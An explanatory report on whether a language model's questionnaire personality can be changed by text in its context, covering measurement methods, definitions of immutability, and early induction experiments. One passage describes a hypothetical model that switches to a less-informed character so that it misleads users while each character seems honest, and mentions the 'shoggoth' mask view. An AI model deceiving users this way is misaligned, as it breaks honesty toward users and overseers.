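# Whether a language model's personality can be changed through its context, or is fixed

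## What a language model's personality is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving models the personality questionnaires that psychologists give to people, and the answers are usually those of a friendly, orderly and calm person. The scores a model gets when nobody has requested a personality are called its default profile. Researchers disagree about whether text placed before the questions, such as a description of a shy and anxious person, can turn that profile into a different one. Some early studies reported that most models kept their default profile, while later ones reported large changes. The researchers disagree partly because they measured personality in different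 ways and meant different things by the word.

### How a model produces an answer

What a model writes depends on its weights, its context and chance. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and earlier conversation. Developers often put standing instructions at the start of the context, in a block called the system prompt.

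The program handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*. For a given context, the weights yield a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

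p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer picks. When T is close to zero, the top-scoring token has nearly all the probability, and repeated runs give nearly the same answer. At higher values, less likely tokens are drawn more often. The program draws one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights stay the same throughout. "In-context induction", which means giving a model a personality through text alone, therefore works by changing what the model reads, which changes these probabilities.

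How a model responds to a questionnaire depends on which stages of training it has been through. The first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a questionnaire item, a base model may write another item instead of an answer, because items tend to follow one another in its training text. A later stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to follow requests, typically with examples of good replies and human ratings of the model's own replies. The familiar assistants are all instruction-tuned.

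### The Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types

Psychologists treat a personality trait as a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers measure through observable evidence, such as answers to questionnaire items (Harada and Hamada, 2026, *Psychological Concept Neurons*). The Big Five is the most common set of such traits in academic work. The descriptions below follow *IROTE* (2025), a paper on drawing human-like traits out of models.

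| Trait | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, open-minded | conventional, less imaginative |
| Conscientiousness | disciplined, organised, responsible | disorganised, unreliable |
| Extraversion | sociable, assertive | reserved, cautious |
| Agreeableness | cooperative, empathetic | irritable, sceptical, uncooperative |
| Neuroticism | anxious, insecure | resilient, emotionally stable |

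Several questionnaires measure these five traits. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 statements, its revision the BFI-2 has 60, and a short form called the Mini-IPIP has 20. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead sorts respondents by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). Their combinations give 16 types, each with a four-letter name, such as ENFJ for extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging.

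Psychologists generally prefer the Big Five to the MBTI because a graded score keeps the difference between a mildly outgoing person and a very outgoing one, whereas the MBTI gives both an E. The MBTI also gives two nearly identical people different letters if they fall on either side of the dividing line, so a person's type can easily change on a retest. If each letter came out the same nine times in ten, all four would repeat only about two times in three (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66), even though the person had hardly changed. Short Big Five scales also have limitations, including moderate internal consistency. *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of how people react to a chatbot's personality, cites values of .65 to .77 for the Mini-IPIP in humans, where 1 would mean that the items for a trait were perfectly correlated. The short scales do agree closely with the 50-item version (correlations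 of .85 to .93).

Many studies of models use the MBTI anyway. La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, favored it because types turn the experiment into a classification task, in which researchers request one of 16 types, administer the test, and count how often the requested type comes out. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, add that the MBTI needs only about a seventh-grade reading level, which most models can manage. *coTherapist* (2026), a paper on a small model for mental health professionals, still reports MBTI results alongside those from a 50-item Big Five test.

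Counting only exact matches ignores partial changes. A model that starts as ENFJ and is asked to be ISTP scores zero if it ends up as ISTJ, even though three of its four letters changed as requested. Studies also don't always use the official test. La Cava and Tagarelli needed to run the test around 20,000 times, and the official version costs about $60 each time, so they used the free 60-question test on the website 16Personalities. That test offers seven grades of agreement for each question, whereas Dong and colleagues describe the real MBTI as a series of forced choices between two options.

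### Putting the questions to a model

Researchers usually send each item as a separate request with a fixed set of permitted answers. In a typical prompt, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou told the model to respond as if it were a human taking a personality test, gave it one statement, and asked for only a number from 1 to 5. The answers can also be letters, as in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a system prompt that restricts replies to A, B, C, D or E. La Cava and Tagarelli also shuffled the items to limit any effect of their order, and repeated each test 30 times at each of two temperatures.

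Some researchers submit the whole questionnaire at once, as Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) did with 22 models and 11 questionnaires in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*. When a model answers the full list in one reply, its earlier answers become part of the context for the later ones, so some of the consistency in the resulting profile may come from the model matching what it has already written. One cluster of the explanations these models gave for their answers was about avoiding contradictions.

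The strict answer format is useful because many assistants decline questions about personal opinions and experiences. According to the survey *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the usual remedies are to demand only a number, rephrase the items in the third person, or give the model a role. Each of these adds text to the context, which could itself change the answers.

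One of the two ways to read a model's answer is to let the model write a reply and then look for the chosen option in it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) sent survey items about motives to four Claude models, one item per request. It limited three of the models to five tokens of output, took the digit in each reply as the rating, and counted replies without a digit from 1 to 6 as missing. Only two replies were missing.

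The other method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters or digits, rather than its written answers. Suppose these probabilities are .02, .08, .20, .50 and .20 for the answers 1 to 5. The probability-weighted average answer is 3.78. If a description in the context changes the probabilities to .05, .15, .25, .40 and .15, the average drops to 3.45. The most likely answer is still 4, so written answers at a temperature near zero would show no change. Probabilities can therefore reveal smaller changes than written answers can. However, companies do not always expose them, so studies of commercial assistants often have to rely on written replies.

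### Scoring one trait by hand

The International Personality Item Pool is a public collection of questionnaire statements. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reprints some of its extraversion items, including the four below. Agreement with the first two indicates extraversion. The last two are "reverse-keyed", meaning that agreement indicates the opposite, so the scorer subtracts each answer from 6. The answers here are invented.

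| Statement | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party. | 2 | 2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties. | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot. | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Keep in the background. | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The trait score is the mean of the last column, (2 + 4 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 3.25, which is slightly on the extraverted side of the midpoint.

Reverse-keyed items guard against a respondent who agrees with everything. A model that answered 4 to all four statements would score 4, 4, 2 and 2, for a mean of 3.0, which correctly shows no leaning. Without the reversal, its mean would be 4.0 and it would appear extraverted. This is a real risk with models. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to give identical answers whatever the context.

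Published scores also use different scales. *Vibe Check* reports emotional stability, which is 6 minus neuroticism, so a high score there corresponds to a low score in papers that report neuroticism. Fedorinina and colleagues convert all scores to a range from 0 to 100, where the 3.25 above becomes 56.25 if the original scale runs from 1 to 5.

### Three things called personality

A score of this kind is a self-report because it is based on the model's answers to items about itself. Some researchers use "personality" to mean only this kind of self-report. Fedorinina and colleagues define it as patterns of questionnaire responses and explicitly exclude the human psychological sense. In this report, *questionnaire profile* refers to those patterns.

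Others mean the model's *manner of speaking*. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), a second language model reads a whole dialogue and rates one speaker from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. It is instructed to judge only the observed verbal behaviour, such as tone and word choice, and to give a neutral 3 where the evidence is weak. The method uses neither a questionnaire nor the speaker's description of itself.

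Most people use "personality" to mean something closer to a tendency to act in certain ways across situations. Measuring that tendency requires giving the model a task, and *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted several from experimental psychology. In the risk-taking task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards bring rewards and bad cards bring penalties. In the conformity task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again with a user's opposing opinion attached, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer.

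In people, questionnaire answers, wording and conduct are reasonably consistent with one another, which is why personality questionnaires are useful. Language models may not show the same consistency. A developer can instruct an assistant to sprinkle its replies with "happy to help" without changing its decisions. *Vibe Check* used separate instructions for its chatbot's stance (a "personality key") and its wording ("style cues"), partly out of concern that a personality visible in questionnaires might fade in other tasks. Han and colleagues also found that self-reported traits were poor predictors of what their models did. A study that changes a model's questionnaire profile has therefore shown a change in its answers, but not necessarily in its conduct.

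### The usual default profile

When they aren't asked to adopt a personality, assistant models tend to describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and low in neuroticism. In Dong and colleagues' summary of published results, OpenAI's GPT models score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, while Meta's Llama models show moderate openness and lower conscientiousness and agreeableness. La Cava and Tagarelli tested 12 open models, all with fewer than 50 billion weights, and found that neuroticism was the only trait that was low in almost every model. The exception was Dolphin, an "uncensored" model, which scored 3, the midpoint of the scale.

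Instruction tuning seems to produce much of this default profile. Han and colleagues compared six small base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned models were more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less from run to run. Differences in extraversion and conscientiousness were not statistically significant, so the conscientiousness in the default profile may have some other source, or six pairs of models may be too few to show an effect of tuning.

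ENFJ is the most often quoted result on MBTI-style tests. It was the dominant type among La Cava and Tagarelli's models at low temperature, and Wen and colleagues cite work that found it in ChatGPT across different languages, prompts and question orders. But *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (Pan and Zeng, 2023) classified ChatGPT as ENTJ and GPT-4 as INTJ. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses its own analogue of the MBTI, found mostly ISTJ and ESTJ, and suggests that training rewards clear, logical and decisive replies. All these types share the final J, a preference for planning and structure, while the other three letters vary with the model and the test.

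A recent study found an exception to the calm part of the default profile. Fedorinina and colleagues tested 22 models on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older questionnaire, and almost all scored high in neuroticism; GPT-5.2 was among the few that scored low. The tests were in Russian, and the prompt began by telling the model that it was a human taking a psychological questionnaire. The study does not separate the effects of the language, the questionnaire and that opening line. The opening line seems a plausible cause, because a model answering as an average person could be expected to report an average person's worries, and Fedorinina and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models were constructing an "average" profile. If so, telling a model that it is human is already a mild request for a personality. Measuring an induced change properly requires a baseline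 with the same language, questionnaire and instructions, leaving out only the description of the target personality.

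## What "immutable" could mean

With the right baseline, a researcher can measure how far a description moved a model's scores. That isn't enough to settle whether the model's personality is immutable, because people use "immutable" for at least five claims, and evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Name | Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixity | No context changes the profile. | One context that clearly changes it |
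| Resistance | Contexts change the profile less than the researcher requested. | Induced scores that reach the target |
| Stability | The profile stays where it is when nobody is trying to change it. | Scores that wander between repeated tests, rewordings or unrelated conversations |
| Reversion | The default profile comes back once the context that changed it is gone. | Induced scores that outlast the text that produced them |
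| Permanence | Training cannot change the profile. | A retrained version with a different default profile |

A model's personality profile can be stable without being fixed. Its default scores might be the same in a thousand repeated tests and still change completely after a one-line request.

### One success and many failures

Let S(c) be a model's score on one trait, such as agreeableness, when the context is c and the weights stay the same. The default score is S(c₀), where c₀ is a baseline context that doesn't describe a personality. Answers vary between runs, so S(c) has to be an average over many runs, and a change counts only if it is larger than the usual variation.

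Fixity means that S(c) = S(c₀) for every c. A single context with a clearly different score refutes it, but failed attempts can't prove it because there are too many contexts to try. Llama 3 8B's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token additions to the questionnaire. Finding that 50 prompts have no effect is stronger evidence of fixity if the same prompts have worked on other models, but a better prompt might still work.

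The literal claim that a model's personality is fixed is also too easy to refute. The instruction "answer 1 to every item" will change the scores of almost any model that follows instructions, but nobody would call the result a new personality. The claim becomes interesting when researchers limit c to text that describes or illustrates a kind of person and leave the model to work out the answers. It also has to be about a particular model and trait. Changing one model's personality refutes the general claim that language models have immutable personalities, but it is little evidence about any other model.

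### Measuring how far a profile moved

Resistance is a matter of degree, so it needs a number. The achieved share is the measured shift divided by the requested shift:

achieved share = (S(c) − S(c₀)) / (target − S(c₀))

Suppose a model's default agreeableness is 4.6 on the 1-to-5 scale, the researcher requests 1.0, and the induced score is 3.1. The score has moved 1.5 of the requested 3.6 points, so the achieved share is 42%. If the induced score were 4.8, the score would have moved 0.2 points the wrong way, and the share would be −6%. Shares above 100% are possible when the target lies inside the scale. If the same model ended at 2.2 after a request for 3.0, its achieved share would be 150%.

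The result depends heavily on the target score. The researcher has to choose it, because a request in words, such as "you are a disagreeable person", doesn't specify one. A target of 1.0 describes someone who gives the most disagreeable answer to every item, which few real people would do. If the target were instead the average for disagreeable people in a comparison sample, and that average were 3.0, the same induced score of 3.1 would be 94% of the way there (1.5 points out of 1.6).

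A low share might also mean that the model could not do what the researcher asked. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, discusses a similar ambiguity in fiction. If a character states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure. To tell resistance from inability, a researcher can ask the model to predict how a disagreeable stranger would answer the questionnaire. If it predicts 1s and 2s for the stranger but gives 4s when told to be that person, the 4s reflect resistance. If it predicts 4s for the stranger too, it has probably misinterpreted the description or the items.

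Assistants tend to start near the top of some scales, which leaves little room to raise their scores. With a default of 4.6 and a target of 5.0, the requested shift is only 0.4 points. On a ten-item scale, a one-point change in a single answer moves the mean by 0.1, which is a quarter of that shift. When the target is 1.0, the same change is less than 3% of the requested shift. Near the ceiling, chance changes in a few answers can therefore move the achieved share from zero to 100%. If the default and the target are both 5.0, the formula divides by zero.

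Ceilings can mislead in two ways. A researcher who only checks whether the induced score is high will count 4.6 as a success, even though the description did nothing. One who only compares raw shifts may see the model move 0.4 points when told to be kinder and 1.5 when told to be crueller, and wrongly conclude that it resists kindness. Neuroticism has the same problem at the bottom of the scale. For a typical assistant, the most informative requests go against its default, such as asking for a hostile or anxious character.

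### Removing the context and retraining the model

If the weights are fixed and a new conversation starts from exactly c₀, the model must revert to its default profile, because it computes the same probabilities as before. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, so those later conversations don't start from c₀.

The effect of partial removal is less certain. A developer might delete the description of a shy person but leave the replies that the model wrote while following it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot continues whatever role it has played so far, and that the conversation gradually extends or overwrites the opening description. If so, the old replies alone could sustain the shy personality. The same process also threatens stability, because a user can draw out a different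 character without meaning to.

If "immutable" means permanent, the claim already looks false, because the tuned models in Han and colleagues' study had different default personality profiles from their base versions. The serious disagreement is about how text in the context can affect a model's personality after training.

### The model or the character

Two researchers could agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model's personality had changed, because they define "personality" differently. Suppose a description makes a friendly assistant answer questionnaires and write reviews as a cruel theatre critic. If "personality" means the personality of the character now speaking, it has changed from friendly to cruel. But it hasn't changed if the word means how the model behaves across all contexts. The weights determine that behavior, including how the model responds to a request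 for a cruel critic, so the request only revealed part of what was already there.

On the mapping view, in-context induction cannot change a personality by definition, whatever experiments find. The view doesn't help predict a score, but it has a respectable precedent in psychology. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes a school of psychologists, the interactionists, who think personality consists of differences in how individuals react to situations. A person who is loud at parties and silent in seminars has one personality, which includes both kinds of behaviour.

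Shanahan and colleagues are closer to the character view. They distinguish the simulator, which is the model plus the procedure that picks its words, from the simulacra, which are the characters it can produce. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and there is no "true authentic voice" underneath the characters. A user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has therefore shown only that the model can produce a threatening character.

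They also doubt that the model settles on one character at a time. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot normally picks nothing, unless it writes its choice in hidden notes, and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Personality descriptions may work the same way. "A shy accountant" doesn't specify whether the accountant is kind, so agreeableness could vary from run to run.

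Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models and say that the effect of later training is unclear. The argument therefore leaves out all the familiar assistants, which have had such training.

Marks and colleagues apply a similar idea to trained assistants. In their account, the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. The default profile would then be the Assistant's. They treat each training example as evidence about who is speaking, so training moves the Assistant towards the sort of character who would reply that way to that input. Text in the context can also be evidence, and they cite work in which system prompts, examples in the context and training data all shifted traits through the same internal signals. If they are right, a default personality and an induced one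 are the same kind of thing, but training has made the default much more likely to appear.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they compare it with several alternatives. On one view, the model is like an operating system, and only the characters running on it have goals. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. Changing the mask would then not change the creature's own goals.

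An intermediate possibility is that the model has a simple mechanism for choosing which character replies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know, so his answer is honest, but the system as a whole misleads the user. This is a good argument for the mapping view, because the problem lies in the switch between characters, and a questionnaire given to either one would show no dishonesty.

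Part of the dispute may be testable. A researcher could ask a model to play many different characters and look for something that stays the same in all of them. If each character came out half a point more agreeable than its description called for, the researcher could reasonably attribute the extra half point to the model. The test should include moderate characters, because a habit of avoiding extreme answers could account for some of the extra agreeableness in very hostile ones. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's side of a conversation, it favoured coin-toss results that led to the tasks it prefers, which hints that preferences can spread beyond the Assistant.

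### An actor, a job applicant and a constant answer

If an actor playing a murderer filled in a personality test in character, nobody would say that the actor's personality had changed. On the mapping view, this is because playing a murderer on stage and being kind at home are both part of how the actor responds to situations. On the character view, the answers accurately describe the murderer, who is a different person from the actor. It is easy to distinguish a human actor from the role because the actor goes home after the show. The distinction is harder to make for a model because it always writes within some context.

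A model that drops the Assistant character does not necessarily take on another persona. Marks and colleagues cite a case in which users asked an assistant to repeat one word many times, and it eventually produced text resembling its training data. Shanahan and colleagues think a better comparison is an improvising performer, who works out the part along the way.

An applicant for a sales job might answer every extraversion item as a sociable person would, then stay as quiet as ever at work. The questionnaire score has changed, but on either view the applicant's personality has not. On the mapping view, giving flattering answers under pressure was already one of the applicant's habits. On the character view, a character that appears only in questionnaire answers hardly counts as one. S(c) covers only questionnaire scores, so telling faking from real change requires a behavioural task, which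 a model has to do with the description still in its context.

Comparing a model's answers across contexts can also help expose deception. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows the reverse. The dealer has to deceive each of them about something different, so anyone who poses as both customers in separate conversations can catch the deception.

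A model that answers 3 to every item meets the definition of fixity, because its scores are the same in every context. Its achieved share is zero for any target other than 3.0. But it gives the same answer to "Am the life of the party" and "Keep in the background", so its answers are no evidence of a personality, let alone an immutable one. On the mapping view, the model might still behave in varied ways outside the questionnaire. Researchers who report resistance therefore need to show first that the model's answers depend on what the items say.

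For most purposes, the mapping view and the character view describe the same facts in different ways, and which one to use depends on what someone wants to know. A person who talks to a companion chatbot every evening is dealing with a character and will care if it changes. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about the mapping, because users will bring out characters the company never intended.

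### How fixed human personality is

Psychologists have long argued about whether personality is immutable. William James wrote in 1890 that character was "set like plaster" by the age of 30. In *Personality in Adulthood*, McCrae and Costa (2003) recall arguing in 1984 that a person's traits at 30 would remain essentially unchanged into old age. By 2003 they claimed only that stability predominates, with some predictable changes at certain ages. They also distinguished stability from fixity: "Most people do not change—but that does not mean they cannot change."

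Later evidence supports the softer position. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combined longitudinal studies published since 2005, looked separately at people's rankings and at group averages. Rankings on each trait became steadier until young adulthood, with little sign of a further increase after 25. The averages still changed, and emotional stability in particular rose throughout life. If everyone becomes calmer by the same amount, the average changes but the ranking doesn't. Likewise, if a description lowered the agreeableness of ten models by one point each, their ranking would stay the same even though every model had changed.

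Averages can also hide change. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an analysis of several long-running studies in which four of the five traits changed on average through life. Agreeableness did not change on average, but it did change within each study, so the changes presumably cancelled out when the researchers combined the studies.

People can also change through treatment. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) covered 207 studies, with a focus on clinical treatment. Over an average of 24 weeks, trait scores changed by about .37 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to roughly the 64th percentile. The largest changes were in emotional stability, and they persisted in follow-ups after treatment ended. Therapy is therefore more like retraining a model than adding text to its context, since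 a model with fixed weights begins each new conversation from the same default.

Fleeson's research shows how much behaviour can vary without any change in personality. For a few weeks, his participants rated their current behaviour several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7 for each of five traits. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at about .9 with their averages for another. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites results in which differences between people accounted for only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour, and variation within the same person accounted for the rest.

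Fleeson concludes that a personality is best thought of as a distribution of behaviours with a stable centre. In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014) add that the distribution only describes a trait, and that a full theory must also include the mechanisms behind people's different reactions to situations. Those mechanisms are close to what the mapping view calls personality.

If the same approach applies to models, a single induced score is like a record of how someone behaved at one party. The model's distribution also depends on how often each context occurs. Suppose again that a description lowers agreeableness from 4.6 to 3.1. If the description appears in 1% of conversations, the average across conversations falls only to 4.585. If the developer puts it in the system prompt of every conversation, the average falls to 3.1, even though the weights are the same.

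## How text in the context changes a model's answers

Researchers have tried at least five kinds of text to give a model a personality. The kinds differ mainly in how much the model has to infer. The examples below are invented, and all are meant to make the model disagreeable.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Trait name | "You are a disagreeable person." |
| Described character | "You are Martin, a retired surveyor. You correct strangers' grammar and send back gifts you don't like." |
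| Generated portrait | The adjectives "critical, stubborn, cold", which the model itself expands into "You see no reason to apologise, and you assume that people who are nice to you want something." |
| Worked examples | The question "Would you say 'Other people's problems bore me'?" with the answer "Yes", followed by more pairs of the same kind |
| Ambient text | "The neighbours had another baby shower today. I shut the windows." |

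The effect of a trait name depends entirely on what the model associates with the word, although a researcher can grade the trait, for example from "slightly" to "extremely" disagreeable. A character description includes habits from which the model can infer the trait. It also includes details that the researcher didn't mean to test, such as Martin's age and profession, which might lower his openness as well as his agreeableness.

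Worked examples don't name or describe anyone. They usually have the same format as the test, so a model might copy a pattern in the answers, such as always answering "Yes", without connecting it to a kind of person. Researchers can make this harder by mixing statements that the intended character would accept with statements it would reject.

Ambient text, such as a diary entry that a user pastes in for proofreading, contains no instructions, so any effect it has on the model's personality would be accidental.

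### Early evidence from BERT and GPT-2

*Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2022) was one of the first papers to show that text in the context can change a model's answers. It used BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, about one sixty-fifth as many as Llama 3 8B. Both models are old, but neither had any instruction tuning, so the changes in their answers cannot be explained by training to obey requests.

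The models could not take an ordinary questionnaire, so Caron and Srivastava turned 50 items into fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "I am ___ the life of the party". The possible answers were *never*, *rarely*, *sometimes*, *often* and *always*, scored from 1 to 5. Ten items measured each trait, and the scoring formula gave each trait a total between 0 and 40.

In the first experiment, the context was a completed item, such as "I am always the life of the party". Combining ten items with five adverbs gave 50 contexts for each trait. Averaged over all traits, the contexts that pointed most strongly downwards lowered BERT's scores by 3.4 points, and those that pointed most strongly upwards raised them by 4.0. GPT-2's scores fell by 7.3 points and rose by only 1.6, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the two extremes was 7.3 points for BERT and 8.9 for GPT-2, which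 is roughly one standard deviation of human scores, or 0.7 to 0.9 points on the usual scale from 1 to 5.

Caron and Srivastava also checked whether stronger adverbs produced larger shifts. Across context items, the median correlation between adverb strength and the shift in score was 0.84 for BERT and 0.81 for GPT-2. Each item's correlation rests on only five points, one per adverb, and the means were much lower (0.40 and 0.54) because some items moved the score the wrong way. Caron and Srivastava suspected that the models had mishandled double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself."

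Copying is another possible explanation. The item in the context was also in the test, so a model could do well on it by repeating the adverb it had just read. When Caron and Srivastava replaced the answer to the repeated item with the model's default answer, the mean correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40. That correction might not remove the effect of a model repeating the adverb in every answer. Eight of the ten emotional stability items are reverse-keyed, so this repetition would move the score in the expected direction for eight of the ten context items. Emotional stability and conscientiousness had the strongest results, but the repetition would work for only six of the ten conscientiousness items, so copying probably isn't the whole explanation.

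In the second experiment, Caron and Srivastava collected 1,119 replies from Reddit threads in which people described their personalities, and put each reply before the questionnaire. The average shifts were small, between 0 and 4 points, but some replies had large effects. BERT's conscientiousness fell by as much as 17 points and rose by as much as 15. Its agreeableness fell by up to 19 points but never rose by more than 2, even though its default score of 27 left room for a larger increase. The words in the replies mostly had the effects a human reader would expect. "Friendly" was associated with higher extraversion in BERT, and "lack of motivation" with lower conscientiousness.

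In the third experiment, 404 people completed the original questionnaire and described their own personalities in about 75 to 150 words. The models then took the adapted questionnaire with each description as context. Their scores correlated with the people's at up to 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for BERT. At 0.48, the model's scores account for about 23% of the variation among the people. But a correlation only measures whether the scores rise and fall together, so GPT-2 could have scored a shy person lower on extraversion than an outgoing one while barely moving from its default for either.

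The published version, *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models* (2023), added a test of free writing. GPT-2 received a personality statement and a neutral opening, such as "When I talk to others, I", and continued the text for 50 tokens. Caron and Srivastava used the continuation as the context for a fresh questionnaire. The new scores correlated at 0.49 with the scores that the original statement had produced. This suggests that the personality carried over into the writing, although the measurement relied on GPT-2's own questionnaire answers, not human judges, and some continuations repeated the statement.

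### Personality Prompting

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, worked with a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in a version that newer models have long since replaced. They expected several short descriptive sentences to work better than a single instruction, and devised a method called Personality Prompting, or P², to produce them. An invented example for extraversion would go like this:

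1. The researcher writes a simple prompt with the trait name: "You are an extraverted person."
2. The researcher replaces the name with adjectives from psychological research, such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic". For the low end of a trait, the model supplies the opposites.
3. The model writes a short portrait of someone with these qualities: "You start conversations in lifts, and an evening alone makes you restless."

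The portrait then goes into the context before each questionnaire item. The model wrote the portrait, so it should consist of words that the model associates with the trait.

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 120 items, asking for a high score on one trait at a time. The last column below shows the achieved share for their results, with 5.0 as the target.

| Trait requested | No request | Trait name only | P² portrait | Achieved share of P² |
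|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.54 | 69% |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.92 | 93% |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 58% |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.00 | 100% |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 3.75 | 34% |

The trait name worked as well as the portrait for conscientiousness and extraversion, but the portrait did better on the other three traits. The portrait's agreeableness score of 5.00 means that the model gave the most agreeable answer to every item, which exaggerates how a kind person would answer.

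When Jiang and colleagues told the model it was neurotic, its neuroticism score fell below the baseline. The score fell further, to between 1.42 and 1.67, when they named any of the other four traits instead. Adding a sentence of the form "You are a ... person" may therefore lower neuroticism by itself, which would partly explain the drop. Compared with the prompts for the other traits, the word "neurotic" raised the score by about 1.3 points, though this comparison is also imperfect because agreeable and conscientious people may sound calm.

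Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each portrait in five ways. The rephrased openness portraits produced scores from 3.67 to 4.25, compared with 4.54 for the original, and the lowest was only 0.17 above the score with no request. The rephrased neuroticism portraits all produced higher scores than the original, from 3.92 to 4.50. A researcher who tried only the least effective openness portrait could have concluded that GPT-3.5's openness score was hard to change.

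P² had less effect on Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, than on GPT-3.5. The requested traits rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and the portrait of a conscientious person raised extraversion more than the portrait of an extraverted one did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not capture the essence of personality. But the two models were also trained differently, so comparing them can't show that size was the cause.

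These questionnaire tests only covered prompts to increase each trait. Jiang and colleagues also tested prompts to decrease them, using short essays in which GPT-3.5 described what it would do in an invented situation, such as a friend being late for a party full of strangers, or a housemate repainting the writer's bedroom without asking. Fifty people compared the P² essays with essays that the model wrote without a portrait, and judged whether the trait had increased or decreased, so guessing would be right half the time.

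| Trait | Correct judgements, high version | Correct judgements, low version |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 77% | 90% |
| Conscientiousness | 73% | 45% |
| Extraversion | 90% | 92% |
| Agreeableness | 88% | 84% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 74% |

The failure was low conscientiousness. The writer smells a possible gas leak while working late, and the supposedly careless character looked for the source, planned to call the fire department and warned colleagues. The low-agreeableness character was angry about the paint but still promised to explain its feelings respectfully. In both cases the default assistant's personality seems to have persisted. The evidence is thin, however, because the judges saw only one essay for each direction of each trait, and another essay from the same prompt might have done better or worse.

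### Inferring who is speaking

A language model probably learns to play different characters in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a text. The next word often depends on who is writing, so a model will predict it better if it uses earlier sentences as clues to the writer.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gave a mathematical account of this idea, in which a model infers a hidden "concept" from the context and predicts text that fits it. For personality, the concept is the kind of speaker whose words the model is continuing.

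Bayes' rule says how much each clue should count. Suppose there are only two possible speakers, the default assistant and a hostile target character. Then:

odds of the target after n examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

The prior odds are the odds before any examples. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an example is under the target character than under the assistant. If the prior odds are 1 to 99 and each example is three times more likely under the target, the odds after three examples are 27 to 99, which is a probability of 27/126, or about 0.21.

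| Examples | Odds of the target | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 0.985 |

The odds triple with every example, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly moves at first, rises steeply around one half and then levels off.

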